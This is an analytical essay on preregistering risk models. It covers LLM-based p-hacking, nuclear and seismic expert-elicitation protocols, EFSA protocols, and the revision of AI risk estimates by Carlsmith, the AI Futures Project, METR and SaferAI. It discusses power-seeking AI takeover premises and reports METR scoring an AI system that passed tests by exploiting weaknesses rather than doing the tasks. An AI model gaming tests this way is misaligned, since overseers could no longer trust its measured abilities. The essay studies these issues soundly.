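Many researchers now use language models to label data, for example to judge whether a text was written by AI. A researcher can rerun a model with different instructions until its labels support the conclusion they want, then register those instructions and run the model once more. The plan would be registered before the final run, but the researcher would already know the result.

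Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The correct share is 0%, because public chatbots did not yet exist. In the other, the models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day has fewer in about 50% of cases.

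Thomas and colleagues ran 11 setups, with different instructions and settings, on 20 language models. They counted a setup as successfully tuned if it attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the second day for at least 53% of the diaries. They checked whether each successful setup produced the same false result on the next model released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). In March 2026 they registered the procedure. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven setups that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

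The diary figure is less impressive than it looks because the threshold was low. A language model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach the required 53% about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues set the threshold low to detect small shifts, but only two of the 44 false results reached the 59% that a conventional significance test would require. Of all their valid diary runs, 24% met the threshold, and setups that had met it on one model did so on the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time. Most of the false results were therefore probably due to chance, and a fresh set of diaries might have removed them just as well.

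The review task gives better evidence that deliberate tuning fails to carry over from one model to another. Its largest false result attributed 13% of the reviews to AI, and that figure fell to zero on the next model. But some tuning may have carried over, since 26% of the setups that had met the threshold met it again, compared with 12% of all valid runs.

The method has modest drawbacks. In a simulation with real differences added to the diaries, the next model confirmed them about as often as a repeat run of the same model did. Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited about two weeks for the next eligible release. A risk modelling team could use the same idea when a parameter depends on how well an AI system does in a test. The team would register the rule for turning test scores into probabilities before the next system came out, so that it could not choose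 the rule to suit that system's score.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues more broadly for registering studies in which language models replace human participants. It includes a simulation of 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number just seen. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three language models whose results agreed and present the agreement as a robustness check.

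Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registering an experiment is hardly worthwhile when running it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper argues that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because it removes the main obstacle to trying many versions. This applies even more to a risk model in a spreadsheet, which modelers can recalculate for free. The paper's proposed form also includes a question about how many versions researchers tried before registering. That would have been a useful question to put to banks seeking approval of their models, although it relies on honest answers. The paper does not test whether the form changes what researchers report.

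### What carries over to risk models

Most of these studies measured how often results were positive or significant, categories that don't apply to a risk estimate such as $78 million. The closest equivalent would be to check whether published risk estimates cluster just below a limit, as Brodeur and colleagues checked whether results cluster just above the significance threshold. That would require many estimates judged against the same limit, and AI risk has too few.

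A sponsorship gap like the one in cost-effectiveness analyses would be a more useful measure. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Oostrom which found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias in drug trials. This is the most relevant finding here for an AI developer that estimates the risk from its own system. But drug trials produce data that a company can't easily change, whereas a developer could still influence a risk model through its choice of experts.

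Risk modellers have even more reason to avoid vague plans than economists do. Suppose the team behind the invented cyber-attack model registers only that it will "estimate the main steps of an attack and combine them using standard methods". This plan would allow totals from $78 million to $600 million with the same expert answers. An auditor applying the rule Claesen and colleagues used would find no deviation whichever total the team reported. To constrain the result, the registration has to list the steps, define each one and say how the team will treat dependence between them.

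Someone also has to compare the final model with the registered one. Claesen and colleagues had trouble comparing plans with articles because authors left several versions of a plan online or changed their terms between the two. A modelling team can prevent both problems by freezing a single document and keeping the same name for each step.

The team could go further and copy Registered Reports. Outside reviewers would approve the structure and the elicitation protocol before any expert gave an estimate, and the reviewers or a regulator would commit to publishing the total, whatever it was. A developer that paid for the model would then no longer be able to shelve it.

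## Elicitation protocols in nuclear and seismic risk studies

Reactor meltdowns and large earthquakes near nuclear plants are too rare for anyone to estimate their probabilities from records alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore relies partly on expert judgment, and since the 1980s it has developed procedures that specify, before anyone gives an estimate, how to collect that judgment. These procedures are the closest working precedents for AI risk models. They mostly fix the process (who takes part, what they see and in what order) and leave the model open for longer than a preregistration would.

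### How NUREG-1150 questioned its experts

NUREG-1150, which the NRC completed in 1990, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five US plants. *Expert opinion in risk analysis* explains that the NRC needed experts because many of the physical processes in such an accident were too rare or too severe for experiments to settle. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the NRC developed its new process for eliciting expert judgment in response to criticism. The process also allowed a comprehensive uncertainty analysis, which the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had lacked.

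The project staff picked the uncertain quantities they expected to contribute most to the risk, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. They chose experts with a range of opinions, and trained them to express beliefs as probabilities and to resist common biases. The staff then presented each issue with its definition, the relevant data and a suggested way of dividing it into parts. The experts prepared their own analyses and met again to explain their methods to each other. After that meeting, an interviewer asked for their probabilities, usually one expert at a time, so that nobody would adjust an answer to agree with a colleague. The staff combined each expert's answers about the parts into a distribution for the whole issue, a step called recomposition, and averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights.

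The experts could replace the suggested decomposition with their own, but only within an issue. The staff built the overall model, which traced accidents from the first equipment failure to the release of radioactive material, and that model determined which questions the experts received.

Suppose three experts on the invented cyber-attack all put the average chance of success at each step at 0.6. One accepts five independent steps, which gives an estimate of $78 million. Another thinks attackers have two ways into the machine ($109 million), and the third thinks half the attackers are much more skilled than the rest ($169 million). Weighting the three equally gives $119 million. If the modeller had made everyone use the five independent steps and they had still answered 0.6, all three estimates would have been $78 million and the panel would have looked unanimous. Imposing one decomposition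 can therefore hide disagreement about structure and make the estimate look more certain than it is.

If experts choose their own decompositions and all use different parts, nobody can compare their answers step by step or identify the bottleneck, and each expert can tune a private model. A team could instead register one common decomposition and, before requesting any numbers, ask each expert what they would change about it. Or it could let experts choose their own decompositions but register how it will recombine and weight the answers.

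### Two estimates of the same earthquake hazard

Seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. It combines a description of where and how often earthquakes start with a model of how the shaking weakens on its way to the site. Data are sparse in the eastern United States, where a major earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. The US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a similar earthquake might occur elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. According to a review by the National Academies, this advice prompted two large studies in the 1980s.

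The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one of the two studies for the NRC. For the NRC's *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1980), it had already tabulated ten experts' answers to a questionnaire about the region. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, commissioned the other study.

*Imperfect science* (Hanks, 1997) reports that the two studies generally agreed on the median hazard, but that their mean estimates for individual sites differed considerably, in several cases by a factor of 100 or more.

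A few high estimates can pull the mean far above the median, as in SaferAI's ransomware model. If four experts put the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth expert puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 21 times the median.

Livermore recognised that one of its ground-motion experts could dominate the upper end of its results, particularly at rock sites. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1992) also examined why the Livermore and EPRI studies differed, and reported that Livermore had used more ground-motion models, covering a wider range of opinion, and had weighted them very differently. A key difference was how the two studies had elicited expert opinion. Because the studies differed in process, models and weights, comparing their results cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

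EPRI's narrower range wasn't clearly better, either. Some reviewers thought EPRI might have underestimated the uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance.

DOE considered the median a more stable estimate than the mean. Using it would have removed much of the disagreement, but in the example above, the expert who thought the danger was 100 times greater would have had no influence on the result. A regulator who adopts the median because the means disagree is choosing a summary statistic after seeing the results.

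### The SSHAC process

The NRC, DOE and EPRI sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), at first to reconcile the Livermore and EPRI studies. The committee's task changed after it had started, and *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) set out how to run future studies. One of its main findings was that the process used in a study can significantly affect the results. There was little published evidence behind its advice. A National Academies panel complained that the committee claimed to have reviewed a number of earlier studies but cited only Livermore's and EPRI's.

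The NRC has since issued more detailed guidance based on experience, including *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* in 2018. A SSHAC study aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which means the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its upper and lower limits. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether a study has succeeded, so confidence has to come from how well the team followed the process and from the reviewers' endorsement.

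Teams usually represent competing interpretations with a logic tree. Each contested choice becomes a fork, and the team gives every branch a weight that reflects its confidence in that option. For the invented cyber-attack, a team might give 60% to attackers who are all alike and 40% to mixed skill, then 70% to one way into the machine and 30% to two. This gives four combinations:

| Attackers | Ways in | Weight | Expected annual damage |
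|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | One | 42% | $78 million |
| Alike | Two | 18% | $109 million |
| Mixed skill | One | 28% | $169 million |
| Mixed skill | Two | 12% | $205 million |

The weighted mean is $124 million. Trees in real studies can be enormous. In PEGASOS, a study of Swiss nuclear sites, the experts' trees together had about 10²⁶ combinations of branches.

The NRC defines four levels of study. All of them require defined roles, an objective look at the available data and models, full documentation, and reviewers who follow the work as it happens.

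| Level | Who builds the logic tree | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Little or none | At least two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations | At least two |
| 3 | A larger team, which agrees on one tree | Workshops | Four to seven |
| 4 | Each expert or small group, with a facilitator combining the trees | Workshops | Four to seven |

A Level 4 study preserves some of the freedom that NUREG-1150 gave its experts, because each expert can build a tree with a different structure. The facilitator often weights the trees equally but has to justify any choice of weights. The NRC treats Levels 3 and 4 as equally reassuring, and US nuclear projects have favoured Level 3, which takes less work.

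Every study starts with a project plan that covers the participants' roles, the workshops, the schedule and the outputs the sponsor needs. Once the sponsor approves the plan, the team should treat it as final unless significant new information affects the time or resources required. The plan contains no logic tree, so it is closer to a registered elicitation protocol than to a registered model.

At the first workshop in a Level 3 study, experts present the available data. At the second, supporters of rival models defend them to the modelling team, which has to weigh the models impartially. The NRC contrasts this with classical elicitation, which assumes that experts arrive ready to answer. The modelling team can leave out an idea, but it has to explain why. The NRC tells teams not to give a token weight to an interpretation they consider indefensible, because this complicates the model and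 can affect the result in unexpected ways.

The review panel observes the workshops, comments in writing after each one and receives a written reply. At the end, it writes a letter stating whether the team followed the process and whether its technical judgments are defensible. Watching the team choose its model gives the panel more information than a finished report would, including which options the team rejected. Reviewers in the red card and ecology studies, by contrast, could not identify unusual results from a description of the analysis.

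The panel's independence is limited. The sponsor selects the project manager, who selects the panel's chair, and the manager and chair together select the other members. The NRC also accepts that reviewers and modellers will often know each other and may be working together on other projects. An AI developer that sponsored a study on these terms would have an indirect say in who reviewed it. The NRC strongly recommends that regulators also attend the workshops, which helps somewhat.

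### The feedback workshop

By the third workshop, the team has a complete preliminary model, and an analyst has run it to calculate how much each branch contributes to the hazard and to the uncertainty. The team presents the model, and the reviewers, who only observed the discussions at earlier workshops, can now question any part of it. The team then revises the model, sends the analyst the final branches and weights, and briefs the panel. The NRC suggests that the team make no changes after sending the final branches and weights, so the model is locked before the final calculation but after the team has seen preliminary results.

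The NRC is more cautious about early results. For calculations shown at the first workshop, it recommends hiding the actual hazard, for example by dividing all the shaking strengths by a base-case value. The team can then see which issues matter most without learning whether the site is dangerous. For the third workshop, it recommends showing the actual results, because the team may need the extra information to finish the model.

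This is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own warning about reactor designs. If a sponsor has already chosen a design certified for a certain level of shaking, the NRC says it is very important that the experts do not know the numerical results partway through the project, because they would inevitably compare them with the certified level.

The main argument for showing the results is that it helps people find mistakes. If somebody entered the monthly number of attempts as the yearly number, the five-step cyber-attack model would give $6.5 million instead of $78 million, and an expert might well ask why the figure was so low. Feedback also shows the team where to spend its remaining time, and it can reveal that choices with little effect on their own matter in combination.

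The argument against is that the team can now see which changes would produce a more convenient answer. Suppose it knows that the logic tree gives a mean of $124 million and that the limit is $100 million. Raising the weight on identical attackers from 60% to 90% would lower the mean to $96 million without changing any step or probability, and the original 60% was a judgment anyway.

The NRC says that feedback is not a reason to limit a model artificially, and that nobody has to change an assessment because of it. This rule is hard to enforce because a team can usually give a technical reason for a new weight. The reviewers are the main safeguard, but they have seen the same preliminary total as the team. The NRC reports that several projects have managed the risk of anchoring successfully, but an experiment in which only some teams see preliminary totals would be stronger evidence.

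Outsiders may also find it hard to tell what changed. The NRC recommends that teams not describe their preliminary models in detail in the project report, because people who have put effort into writing up an early model become reluctant to revise it. This is reasonable advice about anchoring, but it leaves readers without the comparison they would need to detect tuning. Fixing this would take little work, because the team already gives the analyst a "hazard input document" for the preliminary model, which lists the branches and weights without explaining them. If the team published this next to the final version, with both totals, readers could see that a weight had gone from 60% to 90% and ask why.

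A team could also keep the total hidden at the third workshop and look only at ratios. The invented model starts with identical attackers and one way in. Giving the attackers mixed skill multiplies the damage by 2.2, while adding a second way in multiplies it by 1.4, so the question of skill deserves more work. Ratios would not reveal the error in monthly attempts, because it reduces every branch by the same factor. Someone outside the team would have to check the total and report any mistake, whether it makes the total too high or too low.

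The SSHAC process makes it difficult for a team to ignore a rival theory or an inconvenient dataset, but the team can still change its model's structure after seeing the calculated hazard. Preregistering the model makes such changes visible, though it doesn't ensure that anyone has seriously challenged the structure. AI risk modellers could combine the two by holding the first two workshops, building the preliminary model and registering it before anyone runs it. They could then hold the feedback workshop, and any later change would be a visible deviation from the registered model.

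### Cost, duration and agreement between studies

The NRC compares the cost and duration of the four levels without giving figures, and calls the comparison subjective. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 adds significantly to both. Level 4 costs somewhat more than Level 3 because the facilitator has to meet each expert or group separately.

A Level 3 study has at least three workshops, which usually involve 25 to 50 people, and the NRC suggests at least four working meetings of the modelling team. Each workshop or meeting typically lasts three to five days, so the minimum schedule takes 21 to 35 days, not counting preparation, data collection and writing.

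Most AI risk modelling teams could not afford a study as large as the seismic ones for every new AI system, and the system might be out of date before they finished. A Level 2 study with one added workshop would be more realistic. The NRC has also tried NUREG-2255, its general guidance on expert elicitation, on a small project and published the lessons, so formal elicitation does not always require such a large study.

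The main purpose of the committee's guidelines was to make results more consistent across studies. The NRC says careful use of its guidance will most likely make a hazard estimate more stable and longer-lasting, but it gives no figures from independent teams that followed the process for the same site. The evidence that the process makes results more consistent is therefore weak.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC asked the operators of all US nuclear power plants to reassess their earthquake hazard, and every plant now has a Level 3 study. Teams have also used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. This wide adoption doesn't show that two teams would get the same answers, because regulators may value the process for producing a thorough record that is easier to review.

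A better test than comparing an old study with its replacement would be to give two separate teams the same site and data, as the ammonia plant exercise did, and have both follow the SSHAC process. The team behind a replacement study has new data and usually knows the earlier estimate, so that comparison would not be fair. Even two separate teams might agree partly because they had consulted the same small group of seismologists.

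### Protocols at the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, uses written protocols for a wider range of questions. According to its training course *Protocol development for scientific assessments in food and feed safety*, a protocol sets out an assessment's aim and methods "a priori". EFSA's *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* (2023) replaced a draft framework from 2020 and comes with a template.

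EFSA's scientists begin with problem formulation, in which they turn a request into specific questions and sub-questions. They then choose how to answer each one, for example with published studies, databases, mathematical models or expert judgment, which can range from informal advice to a formal elicitation. An AI risk modeller could likewise record in advance which parameters will come from test results and which from experts. This would stop the modeller from switching to experts after an AI system produced an inconvenient test score.

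EFSA describes its sub-questions in terms of an agent, a pathway, a receptor, an intervention and an output. For the invented cyber-attack, these might be the attacker, the route into the network, the company, a safeguard and the damage. EFSA lets scientists interpret the terms differently between assessments, provided the question stays clear. But it recommends following the standard definitions, and warns that inconsistent use could eventually make assessments harder to compare.

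The guidance doesn't cover the evaluation of regulated products for market approval. Companies have the most to gain from a favourable answer in these evaluations, which would be the closest parallel to a developer seeking approval for its own AI system.

*Standard protocols for plant health scientific assessments* is some evidence that EFSA's scientists use the guidance. It describes three protocols that EFSA's plant health panel wrote for recurring work: classifying pests, assessing imports that need an exemption from EU plant health rules, and quantifying the risk from a pest. A standard protocol is harder to tune than one written for a single assessment, because its authors don't yet know which pests or imports it will apply to. A regulator could likewise write a standard protocol for AI cyber risk and apply it to each new system.

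It is less clear how closely EFSA's finished assessments follow their protocols, or whether the protocols have changed any conclusions. Researchers could start by comparing the assessments with their protocols, as Claesen and colleagues compared psychology articles with their registered plans.

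## How published AI risk estimates were built and revised

AI risk estimates rarely come with the project plans and reviewers' letters that accompany a seismic hazard study. Readers can usually see a modeller's assumptions and overall risk estimate, but not which came first. When the modeller later revises the estimate, readers also need to know whether the model's structure, its parameters, or both changed.

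### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, divided the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

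| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
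| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the premises and the probabilities together, so readers can't tell whether he settled the premises first. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and he acknowledged that his own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. If a modeller's estimate can move tenfold without new evidence, readers would struggle to notice a shift of a few points caused by a convenient choice of structure.

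Carlsmith also tried a shorter structure in an appendix, merging the six premises into three with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The result suggests that the number of steps doesn't matter, but only weakly, because he tried to keep his answers consistent across versions and says he was already used to thinking in six premises. A stronger check would be to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

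In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. His note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed. Doubling either of the 40% figures would be enough, as would raising each of the first five premises by about 15%, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. He could instead have given more weight to routes that the six premises leave out, which would be a change of structure.

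### The same premises with other people's numbers

Carlsmith hoped that separate premises would help people locate their disagreements, and many people put their own numbers into his structure. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had done so without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. He thought he had underestimated the probability of the fourth premise, which concerns $1 trillion of damage, and raised his overall estimate to about 4%. Since he changed only that probability, he must have raised it by about a third.

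Shah used a simple form of blinding by not looking at the original numbers at first. His correction to the fourth premise brought his estimate closer to Carlsmith's 5%, so it would be useful to know whether he made it before or after he looked. The two estimates were not fully independent anyway, since Carlsmith thanks Shah for input on earlier stages of the project.

Open Philanthropy also asked for reviews of the report, and twelve sets of reviewers' estimates are public. Their overall risk estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Most reviewers kept Carlsmith's premises, so most of this spread comes from the parameter values they chose. Fixing a model's structure in advance stops a modeller from changing it later, but it does little to make people agree on the numbers.

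In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about the same premises. The table compares their combined answers with those of Carlsmith and two of the reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 65% |
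| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 80% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 95% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 30% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 30% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. A single overall estimate would have hidden this, along with the fact that part of the gap concerns values, because the last premise is about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power to AI. If the superforecasters had given that premise 95%, as Carlsmith did, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5%.

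The last two rows of the table should match if the premises cover every route to catastrophe and people's answers are consistent. They match for Lifland, but the superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their premise probabilities, and Kokotajlo's is about one and a half times his. Kokotajlo's 65% may include catastrophes that the premises leave out. He also worried that a long chain of premises lowers the total.

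The superforecasters' gap could simply be due to how Good Judgment combined their answers. It took the median answer to each question, and the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate two steps, and answer 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. Multiplying each person's answers first gives 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. Someone who wanted to report a low risk from this panel could do so without changing any answers, by taking the medians before multiplying.

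### Changing the chain itself

Some critics wanted a different structure. In Carlsmith's six-premise version, catastrophe requires all six premises to hold, so humanity is safe if any one of them fails. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the reverse, that survival requires many things to go right. Lifland similarly preferred to ask how the world could reach a state where catastrophe was very unlikely.

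This choice can matter more than any single parameter. Suppose somebody assigns a probability of 80% to each of six conditions. The probability of catastrophe is 26% if all six are needed for catastrophe, but 74% if all six are needed for survival. Carlsmith's appendix also contains versions worded in terms of avoiding catastrophe, which test whether gloomy wording affects the answers. They don't address Soares's objection, because they keep the original logic, in which one failed premise is enough for safety.

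Soares estimated an 85% chance that the systems become possible, a 95% chance that alignment is too hard, and a 95% chance that catastrophe follows, which gives 77% overall. These steps are close to those in Carlsmith's short version, so we can substitute Soares's numbers one at a time. Carlsmith's estimate rises from 4.6% to 6% with the first substitution, 16% with the first two, and 77% with all three. The two therefore appear to disagree about parameters. But if a long chain of steps leads people to give lower estimates, some of that disagreement may come from the structure of the models.

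Carlsmith acknowledges that splitting the argument into six premises may make the estimate too low. People may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. He also accepts that the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He replies that merging premises can also bias the estimate, by hiding how many things must happen. Both concerns are reasonable, and settling the matter would take an experiment that gave different versions of the argument to different people.

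Alex Bates, who had taught modelling in health economics, changed a different assumption. Carlsmith's model doesn't include timing, so it can't account for whether preventive research succeeds before a catastrophe happens. Bates built a version that ends with whichever comes first: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. The probabilities and dates came from a survey Bates had run in 2022. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% without timing and 6.7% with it.

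To see why a clock matters, suppose a catastrophe would come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, with equal chances, and a solution in 2050, 2060 or 2070. The median solution comes five years after the median catastrophe, so in a model that uses only medians, the solution always comes too late. But the solution comes first in three of the nine possible combinations of dates, so allowing for uncertainty about the dates would remove a third of the risk, which is about what Bates found.

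Bates held the probability of each step at its average value to isolate the effect of structure. This is the clearest measurement of a structural change among the published AI risk estimates discussed here, but it has limits. The new structure required inputs that the old one did not include, such as the date when researchers would solve alignment. Some of the risk also moved from AI to other disasters, so the overall risk to humanity fell by less than the 3.1 percentage point drop in AI risk. Bates also set out to show that structure matters and looked for an assumption that would demonstrate it. Someone else could have added more routes to catastrophe and raised the estimate.

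A modeller can also get a low figure by choosing a different summary statistic. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the best estimate at about 1.6%, arguing that the mean is misleading when conditional probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe requires all six steps in a model, and each step is equally likely to have a true probability of 90% or 30%, independently of the others. The average overall probability is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, while the median, with three steps at each value, is 2.0%. The median describes a typical case, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally need the average, which also reflects the cases where the risk is high.

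### Timing forecasts from the AI Futures Project

Risk estimates like these depend partly on forecasts of when AI will reach some capability. Carlsmith based his probability for the first premise on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on work at Open Philanthropy. Raising that probability from 65% to 90% and leaving the others unchanged would raise his total from 5.1% to 7.1%.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its timing estimates partly on the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of its 2025 model, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI in the model can complete tasks of any length within 45 months.

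Critics objected to this structure, partly because it gives too little weight to evidence about current AI systems. The accelerating curve reaches tasks of 2,000 hours, about one working year, in 31 months if it starts from one-hour tasks and in 27 months if it starts from four-hour tasks. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same difference in starting point would move the date by nine months. The group has since replaced the model.

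Its April 2026 update combined new data with a change of judgment. Kokotajlo cut the task length he required from three years to one. A reader who sees only the change in his forecast can't tell how much of it came from the data.

Even a reader who knew all the inputs would find the two effects hard to separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can now do 10-hour tasks, the requirement falls from 6,000 hours to 2,000, and new data lower the estimated doubling time from six months to four. The forecast drops from 55 months to 31. The lower requirement accounts for 9.5 months of that difference if we change it first, but only 6.3 months if we change the doubling time first. Forecasters can deal with this by publishing the forecast with each change alone and with both together. They should also say whether the new data prompted the new requirement, because if so, the two changes count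 the same evidence twice.

### Three scores for one AI system

A measurement can also depend on a structural choice. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time. In June 2026, its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts that the system had passed by exploiting a weakness in the test rather than doing the task.

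The time horizon estimate must be lowest when cheating counts as failure and highest when it counts as success. METR had counted cheating as failure in earlier evaluations, so its existing rule gives 11.3 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half for a forecaster who expects time horizons to double every four months.

The existing rule is useful because nobody chose it for its effect on this score, but it may still be the wrong one. A system that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case scoring a failure understates its ability. A risk modeller might even care more about the cheating, since a system that finds weaknesses in a test may be good at finding them elsewhere. Readers who have a reason to apply a different rule can do so using METR's three figures. A modeller who registers "METR's time horizon" as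 an input should name the scoring rule too, or the input could later take any of three values.

### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI's nine cyber models, from December 2025, have a much more detailed structure than Carlsmith's. Murray and colleagues describe the method in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, steps of an attack and damage.
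3. Estimate each of these without AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change with the indicator.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

To choose scenarios, the team removed implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. It favoured attacks that had been common in the past and attacks where AI seemed likely to help most. It then divided each attack into steps until an expert could estimate every one. The team had rules for when to stop dividing, such as avoiding a step that could fail only for reasons already covered by an earlier one. These rules are good candidates for registration, but applying them still takes judgment, so two teams that followed them could produce different lists of steps.

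The method itself developed as the team built the cyber models. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues describe who contributed to each part:

| Part of the work | Outside experts |
|---|---|
| List of nine scenarios | Four experts, over several rounds |
| Baseline parameters | One expert for each model |
| Effect of AI in one of the models | Nine experts, in two rounds |
| Effect of AI as estimated by language models | One expert, who checked all the values for implausible ones |

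Experts' comments on the baseline also led to changes in the models, so the structure was still open after the team had its first estimates. It was probably more settled by the time the team asked experts how AI would change each parameter, because the experts needed a list of parameters to work from. The estimated effect of AI is therefore less likely than the baseline to have been influenced by late choices about structure.

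The comparison still depends on the model's structure. If AI raises the chance of success at each step of the invented attack from 0.6 to 0.7, the expected damage rises from $78 million to $168 million, a factor of 2.2. With three steps, the same improvement would multiply the damage by 1.6. A structural choice would leave the ratio unchanged only if it multiplied both totals by the same amount, as a change in the assumed damage per attack would.

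To test whether a reviewing expert was paying attention, the team gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about the review of parameters, although the test involved only one person and three falsified numbers. A similar test for structure would involve deleting a necessary step or adding a redundant one, then checking whether the reviewer noticed.

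### From benchmark scores to a total

The indicators came from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts imagined an AI system that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually failed at harder ones. They estimated a parameter for that system, such as the chance that a criminal group with access to it could write a particular kind of malware. The method calls for estimates at about five difficulty levels for each parameter and interpolates between them.

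This gives SaferAI's models some of the protection of pre-specification. For example, suppose experts have estimated that each step of the invented attack has a 0.6 chance of success at one level of difficulty and 0.7 at the next. If a new AI system scores halfway between the two levels, the chance becomes 0.65 and the expected damage becomes $116 million. Nobody has to make a new judgment after seeing the score. The protection ends when AI systems can solve every task in the benchmark, because the team then has to choose a new indicator.

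The human experts used IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method. For each parameter they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The same people estimated every parameter in the model, because considering one parameter helped them with others. But an expert who sees every part of a model can guess the total and adjust an answer to suit it.

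The simulation picks one expert at a time and draws all the parameters from that person's answers. In the earlier invented model, where three experts answered 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively for every step, SaferAI's rule gives a mean total of $139 million. Picking an expert separately for each step would give $78 million. Keeping each expert's answers together makes sense, because someone who is pessimistic about one defence is often pessimistic about the rest.

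Human experts could need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model, so the team also used language models to simulate experts. Language models generated detailed profiles of cybersecurity experts, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and estimated the parameters in the role of each of five experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and a lower total risk.

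Choosing between human and simulated experts is therefore another way to shift a total, and simulated experts are much easier to rerun. A team could change the profiles or instructions until the total looked right, just as researchers can when they use language models to label data. Registering the profiles and instructions would prevent this, and running them on the next language model released would make tuning even harder.

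Murray and colleagues say that AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them mainly so that other experts can say where they disagree.

### Simplifications that SaferAI concedes

Asking for conditional probabilities accounted for much of the dependence within an attack. The team still made several simplifying assumptions, which shift the total in different directions.

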